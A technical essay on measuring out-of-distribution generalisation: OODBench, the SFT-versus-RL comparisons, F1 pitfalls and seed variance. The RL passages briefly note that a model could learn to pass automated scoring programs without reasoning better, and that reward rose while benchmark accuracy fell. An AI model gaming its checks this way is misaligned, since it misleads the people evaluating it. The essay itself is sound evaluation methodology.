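Models that lose more on the hard examples tend to lose less on OOD-H. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two losses is −0.65, although with so few models this could be chance ($p=0.059$). Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 other samples of hard examples in the same way, and the losses on each had a correlation above 0.9 with those on the original sample. Losses range from 12 to 28 points on OOD-H and from 6 to 33 on the hard examples. Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD-H items are among the hard examples, about 4% (the paper prints 0.0406%, a misplaced decimal point).

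This is good evidence that OOD-H items differ from those that are hard for a detector. It also counts against the simple calculation above, which assumes that the same objects are unclear to all models. But objects may be difficult in more than one way. A detector examines regions of an image separately, while CLIP summarises the whole image, so CLIP might miss small background objects that a detector easily detects. Such objects would be hard for many vision-language models even if they were familiar.

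Lin and colleagues also examined 50 models that had trained on COCO photographs and whose developers have published their training data. They applied their sorting method to those photographs and searched the accompanying training texts for the flagged objects. For 49 of the 50 models, they estimated with 95% confidence that the texts mentioned at most 5% of the flagged objects. They infer that at least 89% of comparable open models would meet the same criterion. In doing so, they treat the models as independent, but 13 of the 50 are versions of InternVL2 or InternVL2.5.

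The finding supports the idea that training texts tend not to mention such objects, but it doesn't show that the objects are new to the models. The models could have learned what a cup looks like from thousands of other photographs, and the photographs in this check were also part of the training data.

Lin and colleagues could only compare behaviour for GPT-4o and Gemini. Both models lose about as much accuracy on the OOD items as two InternVL models do. Accuracy would also fall if the OOD items were simply harder, so the drop is weak evidence that the items were unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a model on similar items, as *Super-CLEVR* does with its second set of models, would be a more direct test. If the model's OOD-H accuracy then rose to the ID level, the items were probably unfamiliar, and if it stayed low, they were probably hard.

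### Transfer to other benchmarks

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on one collection of tasks and test it on benchmarks that other people built. *VBVR-Pro* fine-tuned Wan2.2-I2V-A14B this way and tested it on seven benchmarks, and the model's score rose on all of them. It rose from 10.2 to 38.2 on V-ReasonBench and from 25.7 to 52.9 on VideoThinkBench, but only from 62.8 to 66.2 on RISE-Video.

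Some of the largest gains came on tasks like those in the team's own suite, which includes Sudoku and mazes. The V-ReasonBench score for Sudoku rose from 2 to 76. On VideoThinkBench, the scores rose from 0 to 76 for square mazes and from 0 to 100 for hexagonal ones, but stayed at 0 for circular ones. Excluding the three maze categories would reduce the gain in VideoThinkBench's average from 27.2 points to 13.6, while excluding Sudoku would reduce the gain in V-ReasonBench's average only from 28.0 points to 24.2.

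The results on robot scenes are more convincing evidence of transfer, because the pictures look nothing like the generated training puzzles. The reasoning score on these scenes in MME-CoF-Pro rose from 29.5 to 45.4.

A different benchmark usually changes the images, wording, skills and scoring method at once, so a low score could come from any of these changes. A gain could come from better reasoning or just from learning to keep the background steady while one object moves. There is also no matching ID test, so the difference between a model's scores on two benchmarks isn't a generalisation gap. Public benchmarks may also have been part of the pretraining data. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, as the team did, reduces this problem because both versions had the same pretraining.

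### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

These difficulties affect a dispute about how to train pretrained models further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own solutions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a navigation task set in real places. Chu and colleagues tested the models with rules and visual conditions that did not occur in training. RL improved performance on both kinds of test, while SFT did badly. RL also made the model better at recognising what was in the image. However, they ran RL on models that had already been through SFT, and found that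 SFT was necessary to make the output format stable enough for RL to work.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) disputed the general claim in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained four Qwen models on questions from the same sources, with about 50,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 for RL. GRPO and DAPO are RL algorithms. The scores are average accuracies on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

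| Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

SFT beats both RL algorithms on the two weakest models, and RL beats SFT on the strongest. The way GRPO works helps to explain this. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

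$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The model becomes more likely to give answers with positive weights and less likely to give those with negative weights. If all the answers are wrong and earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of failing 32 attempts in a row. SFT avoids this problem by showing the model a correct solution.

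SFT also did about as well with 2,000 examples as GRPO did with 20,000. But the SFT examples contained full solutions written by Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, while GRPO used a reward based mainly on whether the final answer was right. So each SFT example carried more information, some of it from a stronger model.

Yu and colleagues tested generalisation by running the trained models on five visual benchmarks that involve little mathematics. The averages for SFT and RL were mostly within two points of each other. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average fell from 69.3% to 67.4% after SFT, 67.1% after GRPO and 65.8% after DAPO. SFT and GRPO differed more on individual benchmarks. On RealWorldQA, SFT lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%, while GRPO raised it to 70.1%. On MMVet-Hard, which has open-ended questions, SFT barely changed the score (from 56.1% to 55.6%), but GRPO lowered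 it to 48.9%.

SFT did more damage to other abilities when the solutions came from outside the Qwen family. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on solutions that resemble a model's own output disturbs less of what it already knows, which would also explain why RL tends to preserve old abilities. However, during RL training with GRPO, the reward kept rising after accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks had begun to fall, so the model was overfitting to its training questions.

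These results don't refute Chu and colleagues' findings, because that study changed the rules or appearance of a task the model had practised rather than moving to different benchmarks. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments mainly covered Qwen models and mathematical reasoning.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's advantage to the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. GRPO already filters in a similar way, since models get no training signal from questions they always or never answer correctly.

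*VBVR-Pro* offers a comparison with a known split. The team took a smaller video model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, that had already undergone SFT on the 250 training tasks, and trained it further on 50,000 examples from the 50 ID tasks, using either more SFT or RL. The RL reward came either from a vision-language model that judged each video or from the task-specific scoring programs.

In the main comparison, the RL and SFT models used different samplers, the procedures that turn random noise into a video. The RL models used CPS, which adds fresh noise at every step and so depends more on the inference seed, while the SFT model used UniPC. The last two columns show the results with UniPC for all models.

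| Further training | ID | OOD | ID, all with UniPC | OOD, all with UniPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.300 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| SFT | 0.679 | 0.328 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| RL, model as judge | 0.671 | 0.345 | 0.653 | 0.342 |
| RL, scoring programs | 0.719 | 0.377 | 0.696 | 0.347 |

In the main comparison, RL with the scoring programs leads SFT by 0.049 on the OOD tasks. With the same sampler, the lead is 0.019, although the SFT model still took 50 sampling steps and the RL models took 30. Each score is an average over only 250 puzzles, so a lead of 0.019 could be chance.

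The scoring programs may also favour the model that trained on them. The OOD tasks have their own programs, but many programs check similar things, such as whether the background stays the same and whether objects move without jumping. A model could learn to pass these checks without reasoning any better. The checks can affect scores considerably. In the RL run with a model as judge, the backgrounds turned grey around the 500th training step and the scores dropped, although most of the moves in the foreground were still correct.

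SFT on 250 tasks raised the OOD score from 0.122 to 0.300, and further SFT raised it to 0.328. The first gain was larger than what either kind of RL added afterwards, but that stage used 25 times as many examples, so this doesn't make SFT the better method. It does show that SFT can generalise to new tasks, and not just memorise, when the training tasks are varied enough.

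## What an aggregate F1 score hides

Most of the scores so far have been accuracies, but many papers report an F1 score instead, often as one average over all classes. This average can differ between the ID and OOD splits for reasons unrelated to how well the model generalises, and it can also hide a real drop in performance.

### From a confusion matrix to one number

Suppose a network names the shape in each of 100 pictures. A confusion matrix counts its answers, with a row for each true shape and a column for each predicted shape.

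| True shape | Called square | Called circle | Called triangle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Circle | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Triangle | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 38 | 2 | 100 |

Recall is the share of a class that the network finds. It finds 24 of the 30 circles, so its recall for circles is 0.80. Precision is the share of its "circle" answers that are right, which is 24 of 38, or 0.63. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

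$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

For circles, the model has 24 true positives ($TP$, circles it found), 14 false positives ($FP$, other shapes it labeled as circles), and 6 false negatives ($FN$, circles it missed). The F1 score is therefore 48/68, or 0.71. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. For triangles, precision is 1.00 and recall is 0.20, so F1 is only 0.33.

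Macro F1 is the average of the three class scores (0.90, 0.71 and 0.33), which is 0.65. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before applying the formula. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label, because every wrong answer is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Here it is 0.80. The two averages differ mainly because of the triangles, which make up a tenth of the pictures but have a third of the weight in macro F1.

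### A gap without a change in behaviour

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of test items that belong to a class. The table shows how a hypothetical detector scores on three test sets that differ only in how many images contain a pedestrian. The detector finds 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 10% of the images without one.

| Images with a pedestrian | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
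| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| F1 for "pedestrian" | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With $t$ as the share of positives found, $f$ as the rate of false alarms and $\pi$ as the prevalence,

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f+\pi}.$$

If half of the ID images and a tenth of the OOD images contain a pedestrian, the detector has an F1 gap of 26 points even though it behaves identically on both splits. Macro F1 reduces this gap to 11 points.

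The F1 score can also rise when a detector performs worse. Suppose 10% of the ID images and 50% of the OOD images contain a pedestrian, and the detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in the ID set but only 70% in the OOD set. Its F1 score rises from 0.64 to 0.78, although the share of pedestrians it misses triples.

Class frequencies can affect F1, and designers of OOD splits often change them on purpose, as in VQA-CP. In other splits the change is a side effect. In SDD-OIA, the traffic task with the emergency rule, DeepProbLog's average F1 over the four actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, the generator first picks the correct actions and then builds a scene to match. A designer can therefore give each action the same frequency in both splits, which would rule out a change in label frequencies as a cause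 of the drop.

But keeping the share of "stop" labels equal across the splits would shift the prevalence of the concepts. Suppose "stop" is correct in half of the images under both rules. Under the ordinary rule, a third of the stop images might have only a pedestrian, a third only a red light and a third both, so a third of all images have a pedestrian. Under the emergency rule, only pedestrians require a stop, so half of all images must have one. The detector's F1 score for pedestrians would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 even though the detector had not improved.

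### High scores for guessing

On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, so its F1 score for "yes" is 0.67. If a fraction $\pi$ of the correct answers are "yes", the same model scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.18 when $\pi$ is 0.1. An average over many yes-or-no concepts, like the one *rsbench* uses for its 21 driving concepts, therefore combines scores with very different baselines.

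The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this kind of guessing. It is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted answers when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TN$ is the number of true negatives. It is 1 for a perfect model, about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth and −1 for a model that is always wrong. For a model that always says "yes", the formula gives 0/0, which analysts usually count as 0.

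OODBench, the test of unfamiliar objects in photographs, has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Lin and colleagues give 0.50 as the chance level for F1. That is right for a coin flip, but always answering "yes" does better. GPT-4o's scores on OOD-H, the harder of the two OOD sets, show why this matters:

| Source of the photographs | Accuracy | F1 for "yes" | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 70.5% | 0.72 | 0.41 |
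| LVIS | 41.7% | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 58.9% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 81.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| All four | 65.1% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Always "yes" | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0 |

GPT-4o's overall F1 score is almost the same as that of a model that ignores the image. Its accuracy and MCC show that it does use the image, though not very well. On nuScenes, its F1 score is lower than it would be if it always gave the same answer, even though its answers are better than chance.

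The combined row also hides GPT-4o's result on LVIS, which is worse than chance. The model answers "no" to 52% of the questions asking whether an object is in the picture and "yes" to about 64% of those asking whether it is absent. It evidently tends to answer as if the object is absent, rather than guessing.

The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison of generalisation gaps:

| Measure | GPT-4o: ID, OOD-H | Gap | LLaVA-NeXT-8B: ID, OOD-H | Gap |
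|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92, 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.85, 0.63 | 0.22 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.92, 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.32 |
| MCC | 0.84, 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70, 0.29 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o has the larger gap in accuracy and MCC, but LLaVA-NeXT has the larger gap in F1. LLaVA-NeXT answers "no" to about 72% of the OOD-H questions, which lowers its recall for "yes" to 0.41. If "no" were the positive class, LLaVA-NeXT would have the higher OOD-H F1, at 0.70 against 0.63 for GPT-4o. The F1 comparison therefore depends on which answer is treated as positive, and that choice is arbitrary in this test because each object appears in one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no".

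F1 also treats precision and recall symmetrically, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model misses objects or raises false alarms. OODBench's main results, for example, almost certainly swap precision and recall for DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For DeepSeek-VL2-Small on OOD-H, they list a precision of 30.4% and a recall of 77.1%. On a balanced set, those values would mean the model answered "yes" to more questions than the set contains. Swapping them gives exactly the published accuracy of 60.7% and leaves the F1 score at 0.44.

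MCC still depends on prevalence. For the pedestrian detector, it falls from 0.80 to 0.62 and then to 0.26 as pedestrians become rarer. This is not a concern on balanced sets like OODBench, where MCC is usually close to the chance-corrected accuracy. Both are 0.30 for GPT-4o on OOD-H.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Even when a paper specifies "macro F1", readers may not know which formula it uses. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two in use. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 in the second way.

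Suppose a test has ten items of class A and five of class B, and a model mislabels five of the A items as B and labels the rest correctly.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Class B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first formula gives 0.67, and the second gives 0.75, the harmonic mean of 0.75 and 0.75. The second is higher because it combines the good precision of one class with the good recall of the other, although neither class scores well on both.

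Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first, that the two agree only if precision equals recall in every class, and that the difference can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a model classifies 100 items of each class correctly and mistakes 10,000 items of one class for the other. The first formula gives 0.02 and the second 0.50. If the errors are split evenly between the two classes, both formulas give 0.02.

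The formulas can also rank models differently. In another example, making a model more biased towards one class raised its score under the second formula from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered its score under the first from 0.49 to 0.48. A distribution shift often makes a model favour certain answers, in which case the second formula would understate the loss on an OOD test. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula and ask researchers to at least say which one they use.

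A third average, weighted F1, weights each class's score by how common the class is. Depending on the average, the network that names shapes scores 0.65 or 0.72 (the two versions of macro F1), 0.79 (weighted F1) or 0.80 (micro F1). A careless reader could mistake the difference between two of these scores for a generalisation gap.

### Classes missing from a split

If a class appears in neither the true labels nor the predictions, its F1 score is 0/0. Some OOD splits make this likely. For instance, the digits in *rsbench*'s MNAdd-EvenOdd task can be divided into even and odd domains, so a test on the even domain has only five of the ten digits.

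Suppose a network has an F1 score of 0.90 on each of those five digits and never predicts an odd one. Its macro F1 depends on how the software treats the other five:

| Treatment of the missing digits | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.90 |
| Counted as 0 | 0.45 |
| Counted as 1 | 0.95 |

According to its documentation, scikit-learn's widely used `f1_score` function returns 0 and a warning by default when a score is undefined. Users can change this with the `zero_division` setting. An older version allowed only 0 or 1, and a later one added the option of leaving undefined scores out of the average. Hugging Face, whose library offers the same measure, notes that labels a user lists but that don't occur in the data count as 0 in a macro average. A network that scores 0.90 on all ten ID digits could therefore appear to have a gap of 45 points just because the evaluation code lists all ten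 digits for both splits.

Leaving out missing classes doesn't fully solve the problem. If the network misclassifies a single even digit as a 7, class 7 has one false positive, and its F1 score changes from undefined to 0. That one mistake brings a sixth class into the average and lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.75. It is safer to fix the list of classes in advance, using only those with true examples in the split, and to count predictions of any other class separately.

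Concept collapse measures how few concept values a network uses. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* specifies that the total includes every value that occurs in either the test labels or the predictions. An F1 score needs an equally explicit rule for which classes to count whenever the ID and OOD splits contain different classes.

### What to report beside F1

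The most useful addition is a confusion matrix for each split, given as counts. Readers can use it to calculate the prevalence of each class and every measure in this section. For tasks with many separate yes-or-no concepts, four counts per concept are enough. If full matrices do not fit, a table of precision, recall and the number of test items for each class gives most of this information.

A matrix can also show how a model fails. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog and an ordinary neural network had almost the same concept F1, 0.06 and 0.07. The confusion matrices show that DeepProbLog used about half of the digits, while the ordinary network used most of them. (The ordinary network has no explicit concepts, so the researchers had to infer them with a separate and less reliable method.)

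Concept F1 is especially misleading for a network that distinguishes all ten digits perfectly but gives each one the wrong name. Its concept F1 is 0, below the score of about 0.10 expected from random guessing. In the confusion matrix, all the items in each row would fall in one wrong column, and a developer could correct the network just by renaming its outputs.

A comparison between splits also needs a measure that doesn't depend on prevalence. The simplest is macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls of all classes. It is the probability that the model gets an item right if someone first picks a class at random and then an item from that class. With $n$ classes, its expected value is $1/n$ for every strategy that ignores the input, including always giving the same answer. The pedestrian detector's macro recall is 0.90 at every prevalence.

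Researchers who prefer F1 can keep it by reweighting the confusion matrix, a step that Opitz calls prevalence calibration. They multiply the counts for each true class $i$ by

$$\lambda_i=\frac{N}{n\,N_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of test items and $N_i$ the number in class $i$. All classes then have the same total weight. Suppose the detector finds 90% of pedestrians on a balanced ID set and 80% on an OOD set where a tenth of the images have one, with false alarms on 10% of the other images in both. Its F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.59. After calibration, the OOD score is 0.84, so only 6 of the 31 points come from the detector's worse performance and the rest come from prevalence.

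Both remedies give rare classes more influence, which makes the scores noisier. If an OOD split has only five triangles, misclassifying one changes triangle recall by 20 points and, with three classes, macro recall by almost 7. Readers therefore need the number of items per class to judge these scores too.

F1 can still expose errors that accuracy hides. If one image in 100 shows an obstacle, a model that never predicts one has 99% accuracy but an F1 score of 0 for obstacles. Similarly, the network's trouble with triangles showed in its macro F1 but not in its accuracy of 80%.

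F1's dependence on prevalence can be an advantage when classes are as frequent in the test set as they will be in use. With pedestrians in 1% of images, the detector's macro recall is still 0.90, but 92% of its alarms are false. Its F1 score of 0.15 gives a better idea of what using it would be like. Opitz suggests that macro F1 is popular partly because it gives higher scores to models that do well on every class and also predict each class about as often as it occurs. But he finds that papers often justify the choice only by noting class imbalance, without explaining which problem the measure is meant to solve.

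The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, which is wrong for some uses. Lin and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to detect every hazard, so recall matters more to them than its weight in the F1 score. Prevalence distorts comparisons less when researchers test two models on the same test set, because the class frequencies are the same for both. It distorts them most when researchers subtract the F1 score on one split from the F1 score on another.

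## What an average over random seeds hides

Many published scores are averages over several training runs as well as over classes. Two networks that differ only in their training seed can have the same ID score and very different OOD scores, so the average OOD score may be far from both.

### Why runs that agree on ID data can differ on OOD data

In the toy task with red squares and blue circles, the shape rule and the colour rule both fit the training data, so the data don't determine which rule a network learns. The network's design may determine it. If it doesn't, the random initial weights or the random order of the training pictures can.

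D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same score on held-out ID data. If $R(f)$ is the expected error of model $f$ on ID data and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, these models form the set

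$$\mathcal F^*=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R(g)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Some models in $\mathcal F^*$ may use the intended rule and others a shortcut. Selecting a model only by $R$ makes the choice among them arbitrary.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best ID model has to use the shortcut. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that isn't visible in the lesion. If so, a network that ignored it would lose ID accuracy, and every well-trained run should have the same fault.

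This suggests training the same network several times with different seeds and comparing the OOD scores. If they vary widely while the ID scores stay close, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Similar OOD scores don't rule out underspecification, though. If colour is much easier to learn than shape, every run may learn colour, and the scores will be similar even though the training data allow both rules.

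### One hundred runs of one language model

An early demonstration came from language research. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

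The OOD test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second's words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
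|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID sentences | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | Under 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Extra relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

These differences were not visible in the ID scores. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the ID items, and all 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right. A researcher with a single run would have reached the right conclusion about passive sentences, because every run failed on them, but the conclusion about swapped subjects and objects would have depended on the seed.

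Averaging over sentence types also hides the variation. HANS has six main categories, and scores vary greatly between runs in only one, from 5% to 55%. If the other five scores stayed fixed, an average over all six would shrink this 50-point range to about 8 points.

Later work suggests that the runs fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some of the 100 models used grammar, while others treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings where training error is low, with higher error in between. A mean over both groups mostly depends on how many runs ended up in each.

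McCoy and colleagues suggest using networks with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more of the relevant cases. In the toy task, adding some blue squares and red circles to the training set would rule out the colour rule.

### Seeds in the same-different experiments

In visual reasoning, the problem appears in the networks that Tartaglini and colleagues trained to judge whether two objects are the same. Their best model, a CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles, had a median OOD accuracy of 97.8%. Four of its five runs scored close to 100% on all three OOD sets, and the fifth did substantially worse on all three.

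The best convolutional network that Tartaglini and colleagues tested, a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, had a median OOD accuracy of 88.9%. Three of its five runs scored above 80% on every set, but the other two did much worse. Both networks started from fixed pretrained weights, and the researchers say that only how the training images were divided into batches varied between runs. The order of the examples was apparently enough to determine whether a network found the general rule.

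The main table in Tartaglini and colleagues' paper contains only medians, and the median of five runs stays the same however badly the two worst runs do. A mean would fall, but it wouldn't be very informative. If four runs scored 99% and one scored 60%, the median would be 99% and the mean 91%, which isn't close to any run's score. The paper discloses the problem in a footnote and plots every run in an appendix.

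Five runs are too few to show how common the failure is. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.5% to 72% if one run in five fails, and about 5% to 85% if two do. The failures are probably real, because the same runs did badly on three different test sets.

### Reading a mean and a standard deviation

Most papers report a mean and a standard deviation instead of individual runs. Readers can sometimes infer more from these two numbers than the paper states.

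Małkiński and Mańdziuk list STSN, a network that separates each panel into objects, at 51.0 ± 24.8% accuracy over three seeds on I-RAVEN, the repaired puzzle set. The runs could have scored 26%, 51% and 76%, which would mean STSN is erratic. They could also have scored 37%, 37% and 80%, which would mean it usually does badly, or 22%, 65% and 65%, which would mean it usually does fairly well.

STSN's developers had reported 95.7%. One or two unlucky seeds can't explain the difference, because the best of three runs can't exceed their mean by more than $\sqrt2$ standard deviations, which here means it scored at most about 86%. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained all the models in one common setup, which may have suited STSN poorly.

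Another entry looks more like a single failed run. PrAE, a neuro-symbolic model, scored 43.0 ± 26.5% on A-I-RAVEN's regime for colour and the arithmetic rule. On the two neighbouring regimes it scored 62.3% and 55.1%, with standard deviations below one point. Two runs at 58.3%, in line with those regimes, and one at 12.4%, about chance level (12.5%), would produce exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. These run scores are hypothetical, but if the actual ones were similar, no run scored near 43%.

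A standard deviation can also carry a score past its limit. On SDD-OIA, the driving task in *rsbench*, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* lists an ID label F1 of 0.93 ± 0.18 for an ordinary neural network over ten seeds. Adding one standard deviation to the mean gives 1.11, but F1 can't exceed 1. The scores must therefore be lopsided, with most runs above the mean and at least one far below it. For scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that can't exceed 1, the lowest score $m$ satisfies

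$$m\le\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}=0.93-\frac{0.18^2}{0.07}\approx0.47.$$

Allowing for rounding, at least one run scored roughly 0.5 or lower. Many combinations of scores would give exactly the published 0.93 ± 0.18, including nine runs at 0.99 and one at 0.39. In that case, a typical run would score 0.99 rather than 0.93, and the failed run would fall far below the range that "± 0.18" suggests.

On *rsbench*'s task of adding two even or two odd digits, the same kind of network has a label F1 of 0.57 ± 0.38. Five runs at 0.95 and five at 0.19 would give the same mean and spread.

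The generalisation gap adds a further complication. The driving network's OOD score is 0.47 ± 0.19, so its average gap is 0.46. The spread of the gap depends on whether the runs with high ID scores also have high OOD scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across runs, then

$$\sigma_G^2=\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2+\sigma_{\text{OOD}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{ID}}\,\sigma_{\text{OOD}}.$$

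With these standard deviations, $\sigma_G$ could be anything from 0.01 to 0.37. Suppose the run at 0.39 had failed to learn the task and also scored 0.39 on the OOD test. Its gap would be zero, and the other nine runs would have an average gap of 0.51. Including the failed run in the average would make the network appear to generalise better than it usually does.

### Opposite errors that average out

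Averages over runs are especially misleading for concepts. Suppose an image shows two handwritten bits and its label is their XOR. Flipping both bits leaves the XOR unchanged, so a run trained only on the labels may learn either the correct reading or the flipped one.

Suppose half of the runs learn the bits correctly and half learn them flipped:

| Runs | Concept accuracy of each run | Mean concept accuracy | Label accuracy |
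|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half flipped | 100% or 0% | 50% | 100% |
| All guess each bit | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mean concept accuracy of 50% looks like guessing, although every run distinguishes the two bits perfectly. Each run's confusion matrix would show the problem, but adding the matrices together would hide it, since the total would have equal counts in all four cells.

The label accuracy gives a clue in this example, but that depends on the task. If the label were "true" for nearly every image, a model that guessed the bits could also get high label accuracy.

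### How many runs are enough

If a failure affects a share $q$ of training runs, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Runs | Chance of missing a failure that hits 1 run in 5 | Chance of missing one that hits 1 in 10 | Upper limit after no failures |
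|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 26% |

Every A-I-RAVEN score is based on three seeds, which would miss a failure like the squiggle-trained transformer's about half the time. Researchers would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if a method fails in one run out of five, and 29 if it fails in one out of ten. A tiny standard deviation over three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

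### What to report for each run

The simplest remedy is to publish each run's ID score, OOD score and the gap between them. For ten runs, this takes ten rows in an appendix or a plot like the one by Tartaglini and colleagues. Readers can then see whether a low OOD score came from a run that had learned the task or from one whose training had failed altogether.

The main text should at least give the worst run's score beside the mean. The worst score tends to fall as researchers add runs, so it is comparable only between methods with the same number of runs. It also depends partly on luck with the test items.

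*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured how much of the variation between training runs comes from the particular test items. It used 1,000 runs each of a smaller and a larger version of BERT on a language task. For the smaller version, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of items, so about 93% of the variance came from the particular test items. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variance reflected real differences between the trained models.

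Researchers can check whether the differences between runs are real by splitting the OOD test set in half. If the same runs do badly on both halves, the differences probably are real. A similar check on the smaller BERT found almost no real difference, since the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

A bootstrap combines the two sources of uncertainty. Ying and colleagues used one to compare other methods with their own training method, which relies on annotations of the important image parts. It works on a table with a row for each training run and a column for each test question, where each cell contains 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The computer draws as many rows as the table has, at random and allowing repeats, does the same with the columns, and calculates the accuracy of the resulting table. After 10,000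 repetitions, the middle 95% of the accuracies form the confidence interval. For a generalisation gap, each repetition should use the same drawn runs for both the ID and the OOD score.

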